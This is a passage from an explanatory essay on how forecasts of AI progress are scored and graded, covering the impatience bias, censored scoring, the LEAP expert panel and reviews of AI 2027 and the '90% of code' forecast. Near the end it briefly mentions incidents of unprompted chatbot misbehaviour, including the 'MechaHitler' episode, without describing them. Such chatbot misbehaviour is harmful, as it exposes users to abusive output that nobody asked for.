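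For events that happen half the time, the gap between the two kinds of question was about 5.7 points when Hoga and Lehmann kept only each person's first forecast on a question, and 3.4 points when they kept only the last. This decline is consistent with impatience, because there is less waiting left at the end, but also with any error that people correct as news comes in.

Hoga and Lehmann suggest a controlled experiment for future work, which could settle the matter. Researchers could give two random groups the same early-resolving question, then score one group as soon as the event happened and the other only at the deadline. Both groups would have the same mistaken ideas about change, so a difference between their forecasts would show impatience.

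The study contains little evidence about AI. AI questions made up 2% of the forecasts on fixed-date questions and 3% of those on early-resolving ones, roughly 5,500 out of 215,000 in total. Most forecasts covered less than a year. Hoga and Lehmann expect the distortion to grow with the forecast horizon, but most long-range questions hadn't reached their deadlines and so weren't in the data. Grouping the resolved questions by how long they took would have reintroduced the surprisingly-early bias, since the questions that resolved quickly are by definition those whose events happened soon.

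The overstatement may even have helped on AI benchmarks, where forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and on Hypermind gave far too little probability to high scores. If impatience raises the probability forecasters give to early progress and a general underestimate of AI lowers it, the two errors partly cancel out. A forecaster could then look well calibrated on these questions but do worse on ones where only one of the errors applies.

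### Scoring forecasts before the event has happened

Waiting for a deadline is impractical when it is decades away. Statisticians call an event right-censored if it hasn't happened by the time of scoring, so its date, if it ever happens, is unknown. This is normal for forecasts of when AI will reach some ability.

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, worked out how to score forecasts of when an event will happen if observation stops at a fixed time. They simulated 10,000 products whose time to failure was the sum of three random delays and averaged six months. One forecaster knew the length of two of the delays and the correct odds for the third. Another knew the same two delays but expected the third to average half its true length. The first forecaster was better by construction, and also had the better average continuous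 ranked probability score (CRPS, where lower is better) over all the products, at 0.495 against 0.576.

After four months, only 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, the forecaster who expected failures too early scored 0.237 and the correct forecaster scored 0.315. Lower scores are better, so the ranking was reversed. A scoring method that other researchers had proposed for censored data also ranked the too-early forecaster first.

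The repair is to score everybody on everything up to the cutoff and nothing beyond it. For a cutoff τ, an actual date *t* and a forecast probability *F*(*s*) that the event has happened by time *s*, the score is

CRPS up to τ = ∫₀^τ (*F*(*s*) − **1**{*s* ≥ *t*})² d*s*

This is the ordinary CRPS with the integral stopped at the cutoff, and it is one of the threshold-weighted scores. If the event hasn't happened by the cutoff, the penalty depends on how much probability the forecaster put on earlier dates. With a six-month cutoff, the correct forecaster in the simulation again had the better score, 0.232 against 0.275.

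Suppose two people forecast at the start of 2026 when AI will reach a milestone. One expects fast progress and spreads probability evenly over the next five years, while the other expects slower progress and spreads it evenly over the next ten. Somebody scores both forecasts at the end of 2028.

| What has happened by the end of 2028 | Fast view | Slow view |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone reached at the end of 2026 | 0.76 | 1.29 |
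| Milestone not reached | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The scores are in years, and lower is better. Both outcomes count, so the scoring date doesn't favor either forecaster. The log score can be corrected in a similar way. If the event has happened, the score uses the forecast's density on the date it happened. If not, it uses the total probability the forecaster gave to dates after the scoring date.

The method can't distinguish between forecasts that differ only after the cutoff. With a 2028 cutoff, medians of 2035 and 2060 both count as "later than 2028". Taggart and colleagues also prove that medians and other percentiles can be scored fairly before all the events have happened, but averages can't. Two forecasts may agree on every date up to 2028 and still have different average dates, because one allows for a long delay afterwards. Nothing that happens before 2028 can show which average is better.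 An "expected year" for human-level AI therefore can't be scored fairly at an early cutoff.

The choice of cutoff still matters when both forecasters are flawed. In the simulation, one forecaster knew only one of the three delays but used the correct odds for the rest, and another knew two delays but made the third far too long. The second forecaster, who expected failures too late, scored better than the first with a six-month cutoff but worse with a twelve-month cutoff. Taggart and colleagues assume a cutoff fixed in advance, so their analysis doesn't cover someone who chooses the scoring date after seeing an impressive new model.

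### The forecaster's dilemma

In public debate, people often choose which forecasts to score after a dramatic event has happened. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated economists who had predicted it and seldom checked how often the same people had predicted crises that never came. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) is named after the problem this creates for honest forecasters. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe is a good strategy.

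They tested this with a simulation in which the outcome was part predictable and part chance. An honest forecaster and an "extremist" both knew the predictable part, but the extremist always added 2.5 to the forecast, even though the outcomes had a standard deviation of only 1. Over all cases, the honest forecaster missed by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, missing by 1.16 on average while the honest forecaster missed by 1.35. Scoring full probability forecasts with the CRPS or the log score gave the same reversal.

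The mathematics is the same as for the impatient forecaster. Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome changes the best report from the true probability to the true probability times the weight, rescaled so that the reports add up to 100%. Impatience gives extra weight to an early yes. Counting only the milestones that have arrived gives the others no weight, so the best report is 100% on every milestone. In the example of the 100 milestones, a forecaster who gave them all 100% would have had a perfect score in December and a very poor one, 0.90, in January.

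*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that merely sorting forecasts by outcome biases the evaluation. In the debate about AI, each breakthrough prompts people to look up who predicted it, which favors the fast view, while each missed deadline prompts others to collect failed predictions, which favors the slow view. On the 90 milestones that didn't arrive, the slow forecaster scores 0.0025 and the fast one 0.04, but that comparison is as misleading as the one based on the ten that did.

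Lerch and colleagues show that sorting by *forecast* is safe. For example, someone can collect every AI forecast of about 20% that a person made, whatever the outcome, and check whether about 20% of the events happened. People who care mostly about extreme outcomes can use a threshold-weighted score, which gives more weight to certain thresholds instead of certain outcomes. The honest forecaster again beat the extremist under such scores. But Lerch and colleagues found that these scores gave little practical help in telling good forecasts from bad ones, because the ordinary log score usually did at least as well.

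### Comparing the remedies

No single change deals with every problem. Some proposals repair the record, some repair the incentive, and all have a cost.

| Remedy | Removes the surprisingly-early bias? | Removes the incentive for impatient forecasters? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out questions whose deadline hasn't passed | Yes | No | Long-range questions go unscored for years |
| Count the time after an early resolution as 0 | No | No, but stops gaming of the average | Correct early calls earn small scores |
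| Score everything up to a preset cutoff | Yes | Yes, if no score arrives sooner | Ignores everything after the cutoff |
| Pay more for scores that arrive later | No | Yes, at the right rate | Each forecaster's impatience is unknown |
| Use several fixed dates | Yes | Yes, if each is scored on its date | More questions, with related answers |

Hoga and Lehmann consider two other options. Platforms could stop rewarding forecasters, but reputation would remain as a reward. Analysts could also lower published forecasts by the estimated size of the distortion, but that size varies with the person and the question, and Hoga and Lehmann warn against applying their Metaculus estimate elsewhere.

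A question writer who prefers fixed dates can replace "When will AI reach this milestone?" with a series of questions asking whether AI will have reached it by the end of 2026, by the end of 2027, and so on. If the milestone arrives in mid-2028, the 2026 and 2027 questions will already have resolved no, and the 2028 question can resolve yes before its deadline.

| Reached by the end of | Fast view | Slow view | Answer | Fast view, Brier score | Slow view, Brier score |
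|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20% | 5% | No | 0.040 | 0.003 |
| 2027 | 45% | 15% | No | 0.203 | 0.023 |
| 2028 | 65% | 25% | Yes | 0.123 | 0.563 |
| 2029 | 80% | 35% | Yes | 0.040 | 0.423 |
| Average | | | | 0.101 | 0.253 |

After two years the forecaster with the slow view is clearly ahead, and deserves to be, because the other thought the milestone was more likely to have arrived by then. After four years the forecaster with the fast view is ahead. With enough dates, the ladder approaches a full forecast of the arrival date, and its total score approaches the CRPS. One event decides all four questions, however, so they aren't independent tests of skill.

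The ladder works only if the platform holds each score until the scheduled date, even when everyone already knows the answer. In mid-2028 the answers for both 2028 and 2029 become known, and if the platform scores them immediately, impatient forecasters again have a reason to lean towards yes. Waiting also weakens the reward for careful work on distant dates, but equally for yes and no.

Switching from dates to a ladder can also change people's answers. The 2016 survey that Levermore scored asked some researchers for the year by which an event had a 50% chance of happening, and others for the probability that it would happen within a set number of years. For high-level machine intelligence, the survey's term for human-level AI, the first group's median answer was 40 years away, but the second group's median probability for 40 years was only 30%. Levermore checked ten of the narrower tasks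 and found that asking for a probability produced slower forecasts for five, the same for three and faster ones for two. A researcher who compares one group's dates with another group's ladder could therefore mistake a difference in wording for a difference between the fast and slow views.

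## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: questions settled by opinion

Asking about a series of fixed dates works only if someone can check on each date whether AI has reached the milestone. Nobody publishes a statistic for broad ideas such as "rapid AI progress". The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, settles some such questions by asking a panel of experts what they think happened. This lets it score forecasts on subjects that no benchmark covers, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's opinions as well as what happens in AI.

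### Who is on the panel

The institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in June 2025. It sends out a survey of five or six questions, called a wave, about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three waves. They include 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also answer the surveys. Superforecasters earn half as much per survey as experts but spend about twice as long on it, a median of 90 minutes compared with 44.

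The experts who responded differ from the full group the institute invited. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees, and 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18%. The institute weights the answers to match the invitees, which barely changes the main results. Weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how strongly people felt about AI before they signed up.

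The institute uses the Brier score for probabilities and squared error for single numbers. For most quantities, panelists give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, and the penalties for the 25th and 75th are lopsided. At the 25th percentile, an overestimate is penalized three times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so forecasters do best by giving the value they think the result is three times as likely to exceed as to fall below. Accurate forecasters can win prizes on top of their fixed payment.

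To settle a question, the institute looks first for published data. If there are none, it plans to ask the panelists for their best estimate of the true value on the resolution date. As a last resort, it can score people's forecasts against one another, but it did not do this for any question in the first three waves.

### The first results

The first report came out in November 2025, before any question was due, so it contains no accuracy results. One of the earliest deadlines was for the best score on FrontierMath by 1 January 2026. Panelists had seen a starting score of 19%, and Epoch AI put the end-of-2025 score at 40.7%, so a forecast of no change would have missed by about 22 percentage points.

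The panel's end-of-2026 forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro and METR task length looked too low within weeks. Both concern the highest result so far, so the surprisingly-early bias applies, and these misses make the panel look more cautious than it was. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

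In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. A mathematics institute selected these seven famous problems in 2000, and only one had been solved at the time of the survey. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, that the company's AI had found. The community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof as correct.

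On a plain reading, that event settles the question as yes for both dates. The median forecasts would then have Brier scores of 0.64 and 0.16. An expert at the 75th percentile, who gave 50% by 2030, would score no better than a coin flip for that date. Alpöge guided the AI for part of the work, so the question could have been hard to settle if it had required AI to solve the problem alone rather than "substantially assist."

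The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that closed on 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This was another event that narrowly failed to count, because Anthropic had already released both models. Forecasters who had expected governments to step in quickly got no credit for it.

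### Three pictures of 2030

In the first wave, the institute described three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. An ability counts if some AI system can do the work about as cheaply and reliably as a professional could in 2025, even if nobody uses it for that work.

- With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. It can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and a household robot can load a dishwasher with occasional help.
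- With moderate progress, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days and write novels that need only normal editing.
- With rapid progress, no freelance software engineer can beat AI, which also writes prize-winning novels and does years of research in days, weeks or months.

The institute then asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress" when it puts that choice to the panel in December 2030. The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

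The outcome will depend partly on who votes. The institute told respondents that computer scientists made up 40% of the panel and economists 10%, but among the 339 experts the shares are 22% and 20%. If the mix changes "significantly", the institute will recruit a new panel with the original mix, though it doesn't define "significantly". The mix may matter little, because the four kinds of expert have given similar forecasts so far.

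Many of the voters will also have made forecasts that the vote will settle. One vote among 300 moves the result by only a third of a percentage point, so voters gain little by voting for their own forecasts. A more serious problem is that people who expected slow progress in 2025 may sincerely see less progress when they look back in 2030.

### A share of votes or a probability?

The first report stated that "the average expert thinks there is a 23% chance" of a world closest to the rapid scenario. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, Bouchard (2025) objected that the institute had asked experts to forecast a share of votes and reported it as a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't give the candidate's chance of winning, which might be 70% or 90%.

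Bouchard also gave the example of a volcano in Iceland. Suppose someone asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that it has erupted. The result will be close to 0% or 100%. If a forecaster thinks an eruption is 51% likely, their best answer under squared error is the mean of the possible results, 51%. Under absolute error it is the median, 100%. The squared-error answer equals the probability of an eruption only because every volcanologist will agree and be right.

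AI experts are unlikely to agree so neatly. Let *p* be the chance that progress is clearly rapid, *a* the share of panelists who would then choose "rapid", and *b* the share who would choose it in any other case. The best answer under squared error is

expected share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, uses similar arithmetic for the chance that the panel as a whole picks "rapid". A person who believes rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if it happens and 20% of the time if it doesn't, should answer 36%.

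The reverse problem is that very different beliefs can lead to the same answer. Each of these four imaginary forecasters should answer 23%.

| Forecaster | Chance of clearly rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" otherwise | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0% | – | 23% | 23% |
| Dan | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Emma | 4% | 90% | 20% | 23% |
| Felix | 38% | 60% | 0% | 23% |

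Carla is certain that AI in 2030 will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and that 23% of panelists will call it rapid. Dan thinks progress will be either unmistakably rapid or nowhere near rapid. Emma expects slow progress, but she also expects enthusiasm to lead a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. Felix expects rapid progress but thinks many panelists would refuse to admit it.

If 23% of the panel chooses "rapid" in 2030, all four forecasters get a perfect score, even though Dan thought that result was impossible. If everyone chooses "rapid", all four get 0.59. Their scores will be equal whatever the result, because they all forecast 23% and the score depends only on the forecast and the result. Asking for the chance that a majority will choose "rapid" would separate them, since they would answer 0%, 23%, 4% and 38%.

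titotal recommends asking people directly how likely each scenario is, which nobody can score, and adding questions that somebody can. One would ask for the probability that each scenario is the panel's most common choice. Another would ask what share of the panel would agree with the forecaster if progress did turn out to be rapid.

### The institute's defense

The institute's researchers replied that they wanted to measure accuracy. In 2030 people may still disagree about how fast AI has progressed, so forecasts of progress itself would have no agreed outcome. A vote gives a number that everyone can check.

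Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, also argued that it helps to ask people what the group will decide. Suppose Bob is so stubborn that he will call progress rapid whatever happens. His own verdict is useless, but he can still forecast his peers' verdict well, and the institute can reward him for doing so. titotal answered that one number can't separate Bob's opinion of AI from his opinion of the panel. The table supports titotal on this point, although Karger is right that a directly stated probability could never be scored.

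Karger also thought the error had little effect on the report, whose five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this but pointed out that readers often take single figures from a report, and that only a few of this report's 18 questions covered AI progress in general.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the text to describe the 23% as the average expert's forecast of the share of panelists who will pick the rapid scenario as the closest match. That is what the question asked for, but some panelists may have answered it differently. The question ran to more than three pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. The institute had already dropped another question, on AI in school lessons, because forecasters interpreted it in opposite ways. The 23% is probably a mixture of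 predicted shares and ordinary probabilities, and nobody can now separate them.

Bouchard originally complained about the scenarios. Even the slowest includes useful household robots by 2030, which Metaculus's forecasters did not expect until about 2032, and none describes AI that hardly improves. Calling the slowest scenario "slow" might push people towards faster forecasts. One of the report's authors replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived, and that "best matching" allows anything below it to count as slow. The 28% for slow progress therefore covers both a standstill and steady improvement, and a forecaster who correctly expected a standstill would score no better than one who expected capable assistants.

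Nobody can tell how much the wording mattered without testing another version. Bouchard cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the median date for advanced AI differed by 69 years between two versions of a question, largely because one referred to "tasks" and the other to "occupations". The versions also differed in other ways, so this change may not explain the whole gap.

The institute has since used the scenarios as conditions for other forecasts. In June 2026 the median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The panel's members think it will most likely choose the moderate scenario, in which case neither condition will have been met.

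### Scoring forecasters on each other's answers

A vote in 2030 is no help with a question about 2100. For such questions the institute has been considering reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what another group of forecasters will answer. The organizers divide the forecasters into two groups that work separately. If *m* is the median forecast of the other group, a person who reports *r* gets a penalty of

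(*r* − *m*)²

The best report is the person's expectation of *m*. If they believe the other group is well informed and careful, their best guess at its answer is their own best estimate of the truth, so their best strategy is to report that estimate honestly. The organizers can calculate the scores as soon as both groups have answered, without waiting for the event.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the main evidence, an experiment that Karger and others published in 2021. In it, 1,284 people recruited online took part in ten forecasting tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to a group with no reward for accuracy, an ordinary proper scoring rule, or reciprocal scoring. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate forecasts than no reward. It was slightly less accurate than the proper scoring rule, but not significantly so, and people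 in those two groups spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources.

These results are encouraging but limited. The experiment was closer to a related method, which scores people against a stand-in for the true answer, than to two groups predicting each other. Researchers could also check its forecasts, whereas reciprocal scoring is meant for forecasts they can't check. A second study did cover an outcome that nobody could observe, so it showed only that the method is practical.

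The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement. Suppose a forecaster has good reasons to give an event 30% but expects the other group's median to be 5%. The forecaster then expects a penalty of 0.06 for reporting 30% and none for reporting 5%. The forecaster who knew GPT-4's score on the MMLU test months before the public would have lost points by using that knowledge, unless the other group also knew.

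The Olympiad forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament show how this could affect the fast and slow views. The median probability of an AI gold medal was 2.3% among superforecasters and 8.6% among domain experts. If each group had been scored on the distance between its own median and the other's, both would have received the same penalty of 0.004 for the 6.3-point gap. When AI won gold, the Brier scores were 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. Reciprocal scoring would have hidden both the experts' greater accuracy and the large error that both groups made.

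Larger groups weaken the objection a little, because one person's quirks hardly move a median and everyone has more reason to look for evidence the other side will also find. But this doesn't help when a whole group lacks some evidence. An unpopular view that later proves right still loses points when it is scored, whether it predicts fast or slow progress. At the time of the first report, the institute was running experiments to choose between several methods of this kind.

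### Accuracy over decades

Few people wrote down probabilities decades ago, so there is little direct evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) scored forecasts experts made in 1988 and 1997, for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. As the forecast period lengthened, accuracy fell faster on subjects where specialists had no advantage even over short periods.

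That pattern gives some weak support to trusting AI specialists, who were more accurate than superforecasters on the tournament's AI outcomes. But nuclear arsenals and borders rarely change, so they are much easier to forecast over 25 years than a fast-moving technology. The specialists' advantage in the 25-year forecasts also depended on a few events. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that it would have grown if Iran had built a nuclear weapon before 2022 and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

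People's forecasting accuracy on other subjects is little help in choosing between their views of AI. Murphy and colleagues compared the AI forecasts of the panel's public members with the same people's accuracy in earlier studies. The correlations were weak, ranging from −0.2 to 0.27. People with worse records expected faster progress on drug discovery and self-driving taxis, while people with better records expected more investment in AI and more use of AI companions. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no relationship between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk.

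The panel could eventually provide better evidence on time horizons, because the same people forecast the same quantity for several dates, such as the best FrontierMath score at the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. Researchers can compare accuracy at different horizons within one question, which avoids the problem in the Metaculus data, where long and short horizons covered different subjects. The institute also plans to repeat old questions from the second year onwards. But the panel won't have results for forecasts spanning decades until the 2040s.

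### How the long-run answers changed

The first question the institute repeated was about AI's effect on society by 2040, rated on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. On this scale, credit cards are level 7, a "technology of the decade", electricity is level 8, a "technology of the century", agriculture is level 9, and the rise of humans is level 10. The institute announced from the start that it would never resolve the question, because the answer is a matter of opinion, and offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead of accurate forecasts.

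The Forecasting Research Institute compared the same people's answers from the first wave (mid-2025) and the eighth (April and May 2026).

| Group | Average level, first wave | Average level, eighth wave | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts the most and halved their distance from the experts. They most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level in the first wave, but had shifted to "technology of the century" by the eighth. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

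Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which these averages don't show. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer. The overall rise fits with AI having beaten several short-run forecasts in the meantime, but it can't show whether the new answers are more accurate.

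The eighth wave also added a question about AGI, which a majority of the panel will settle. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and gives a 75% chance that it happens by 2065.

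The heading of the institute's summary gave 2050 as the median date for AGI but left out the condition. Multiplying the two forecasts gives only a 40% chance that the panel will agree by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% around 2057. These estimates are rough because they combine the medians of separate answers. They also concern when a majority of experts will accept that AGI exists, which could be years after a system first meets the definition.

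## Forecasts graded after the fact: AI 2027 and "90% of code"

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel knew how the institute would settle each question, but many of the best-known forecasts about AI come from interviews, essays and stories and have no resolution criteria. Anyone grading them has to decide what would have counted as success, usually after learning what happened.

A vague forecast gives the grader a lot of freedom. Suppose it has four defensible readings, each with an even chance of coming true. If the readings were independent, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one came true and at least one failed, in which case a supporter and a critic could each choose a reading that supported their view. Readings of the same sentence tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the figure. Even so, people disagreed in this way about two of the most quoted AI forecasts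 of 2025.

### Ninety percent of which code?

At the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, in March 2025, the host asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, how AI would affect jobs. According to the transcript in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said of AI writing 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that "in twelve months, we may be in a world" in which AI writes practically all of it. Singju Post (2025) dates the recording to 11 March.

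The window for 90% therefore ran from 11 June to 11 September 2025. The twelve-month forecast can't fail, because Amodei said only what "may" happen. He gave no probability for either forecast, although in the same conversation he put 70% or 80% on a broader forecast that AI would match Nobel Prize winners within two to four years. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) wrote that Amodei had predicted "up to 90%" within six to nine months. That wording moves the deadline to December 2025 and, read literally, counts any share below 90% as a success.

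The most careful grading is *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published about seven months after the talk. It draws partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. The figures nearest the deadline lead to these verdicts.

| Reading | Estimated share written by AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All code | 20% to 40% at most other businesses (January 2026) | Missed |
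| Lines merged into Anthropic's shared code | About 50% | Missed |
| Lines merged by certain Anthropic teams | About 90% | Met |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Nearer 90% than 50% | Arguable |

Amodei was answering a question about jobs across the economy, so his forecast is best read as covering all code, and on that reading it clearly missed. Amodei preferred a narrower reading. In September 2025 he said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In a later interview he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but limited this to "many teams" when pressed. Redwood Research objects that he did not clearly correct the record, though it doesn't blame the journalists who repeated his first answer.

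Redwood Research had to write the missing resolution criteria itself to reach a verdict. Its rules are sensible, but nobody had agreed to them in March. They count code of the kind that human employees might have written, probably measured by what employees merge. They exclude code that AI produces during its own training, and probably scripts that nobody merges. They also count code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, which makes 90% easier to reach.

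The post's author also worked out what the forecast was worth. If Amodei's median was four and a half months, he was giving about a 65% chance of success within six. The author guesses that they would have earned a little over 1 bit from Amodei, which implies that they would have said about 25%:

log₂(0.75 / 0.35) ≈ 1.1 bits

If a grader accepts the reading about certain teams, the same two probabilities give Amodei log₂(0.65 / 0.25) ≈ 1.4 bits instead. Switching readings shifts their relative score by 2.5 bits, more than the whole Olympiad bet was worth. Neither person had written down a probability in advance.

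The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of what most listeners cared about. Redwood Research thinks 90% would probably make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. A commenter doubted this and would have expected at least a fourfold gain, since engineers are responsible for the quality of what they merge. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, reports that over 80% of the company's merged production code came through Claude and that engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. The rest would then be up to 1.6 times an engineer's entire earlier output, so AI could reach a very high share without replacing any of the code people used to write.

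### "Missed" in the same month as "over 90%"

On 4 September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed the prediction "AI writes 90% of code" as missed. In October, Anthropic reported in the filing for its planned stock-market listing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) changed this to 90% of Claude's own code, which is a different quantity again.

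Both verdicts can be right, because the ledger lists the forecast under 2025 and Anthropic's figure describes one company a year after the deadline. The forecast came true at Amodei's own company in 18 months instead of six, which looks fairly good as a test of his sense of direction. Todd found that AI company leaders had generally been only a little too optimistic, and that readers would have done well to treat "six months" as six to 18. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a forecast of the next decade, but with a window of three to six months, almost any result would count as correct.

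Criteria chosen after a forecast is made can count against predictions of fast AI progress, as the ledger's grading of another forecast shows. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said it was obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", and that people should stop training them. The ledger counts this as correct only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and marks it missed because their number in the US grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The advice about training was certainly bad. But "do better" refers to the quality of the work, and a grader who used diagnostic accuracy would have needed different evidence.

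The ledger lists only one correct prediction, the Olympiad gold medal, and credits it to Yudkowsky. But he had put the chance at 16%, so he thought it would probably not happen. The ledger's record of one success in five is also a weak guide to AI forecasting, because the site selects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

Scores also depend on how graders count partial hits. The State of AI Report, a yearly review that ends with about ten predictions, has graded 69 of them as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits get no credit, 57% if they get half credit and 67% if they get full credit.

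### A scenario as a forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Its authors aimed to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible", so they included dated figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing power, but they didn't give probabilities for them. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. They therefore roughly expected progress to be slower than in the scenario, so a grader can't treat every late milestone as an error in their beliefs.

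The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), which converts each prediction into a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company reaching a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, about two and a half months after publication. OpenAI took about six months, for a pace of roughly 0.4. The project's own figure was 44%.

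They concluded that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was far behind. The scenario expected it to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%.

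### How fifteen predictions became one number

The 65% is an average across categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. The authors preferred to average categories because they consider computing power less informative than direct signs of AI ability.

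Suppose, for example, that the seven computing predictions all have a pace of 1, and the other eight, in four categories of two, all have a pace of 0.5. Weighting each prediction equally gives an overall pace of 0.73, while weighting each category equally gives 0.6. Neither weighting is wrong, but AI 2027 did not specify one when it was published.

The choice affects the forecast of when the scenario's events will happen, because the authors stretch the timetable by the measured pace:

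new date = April 2025 + (scenario's date − April 2025) / pace

| Pace | Coding fully automated (scenario: start of 2027) | Superintelligence (scenario: end of 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| 58%, lowest average of categories | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65%, the headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75%, mean of predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84%, median of predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

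The date for superintelligence moves by about 17 months with no change in the evidence. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their own estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

AI 2027's prediction about METR task length has two grades. Task length was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the 2025 model behind the forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. The first comparison is a better test of the forecasters' reasoning, while the second tests the forecast that readers saw. A reader who relied on the published curve in 2025 would have expected much faster progress than occurred.

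The qualitative predictions left even more room for judgment. The scenario described AI agents that take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack and Teams. The authors saw little use of this, but counted the "spirit" of the prediction as correct because agents were working more independently. The scenario also said that extreme incidents of unprompted chatbot misbehavior would stop. The authors couldn't decide whether the 2025 "MechaHitler" episode counted against them, because it was partly a response to users' prompts. A commenter asked how they could grade the size of the leading company's advantage without naming the company.

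### Other people's grades

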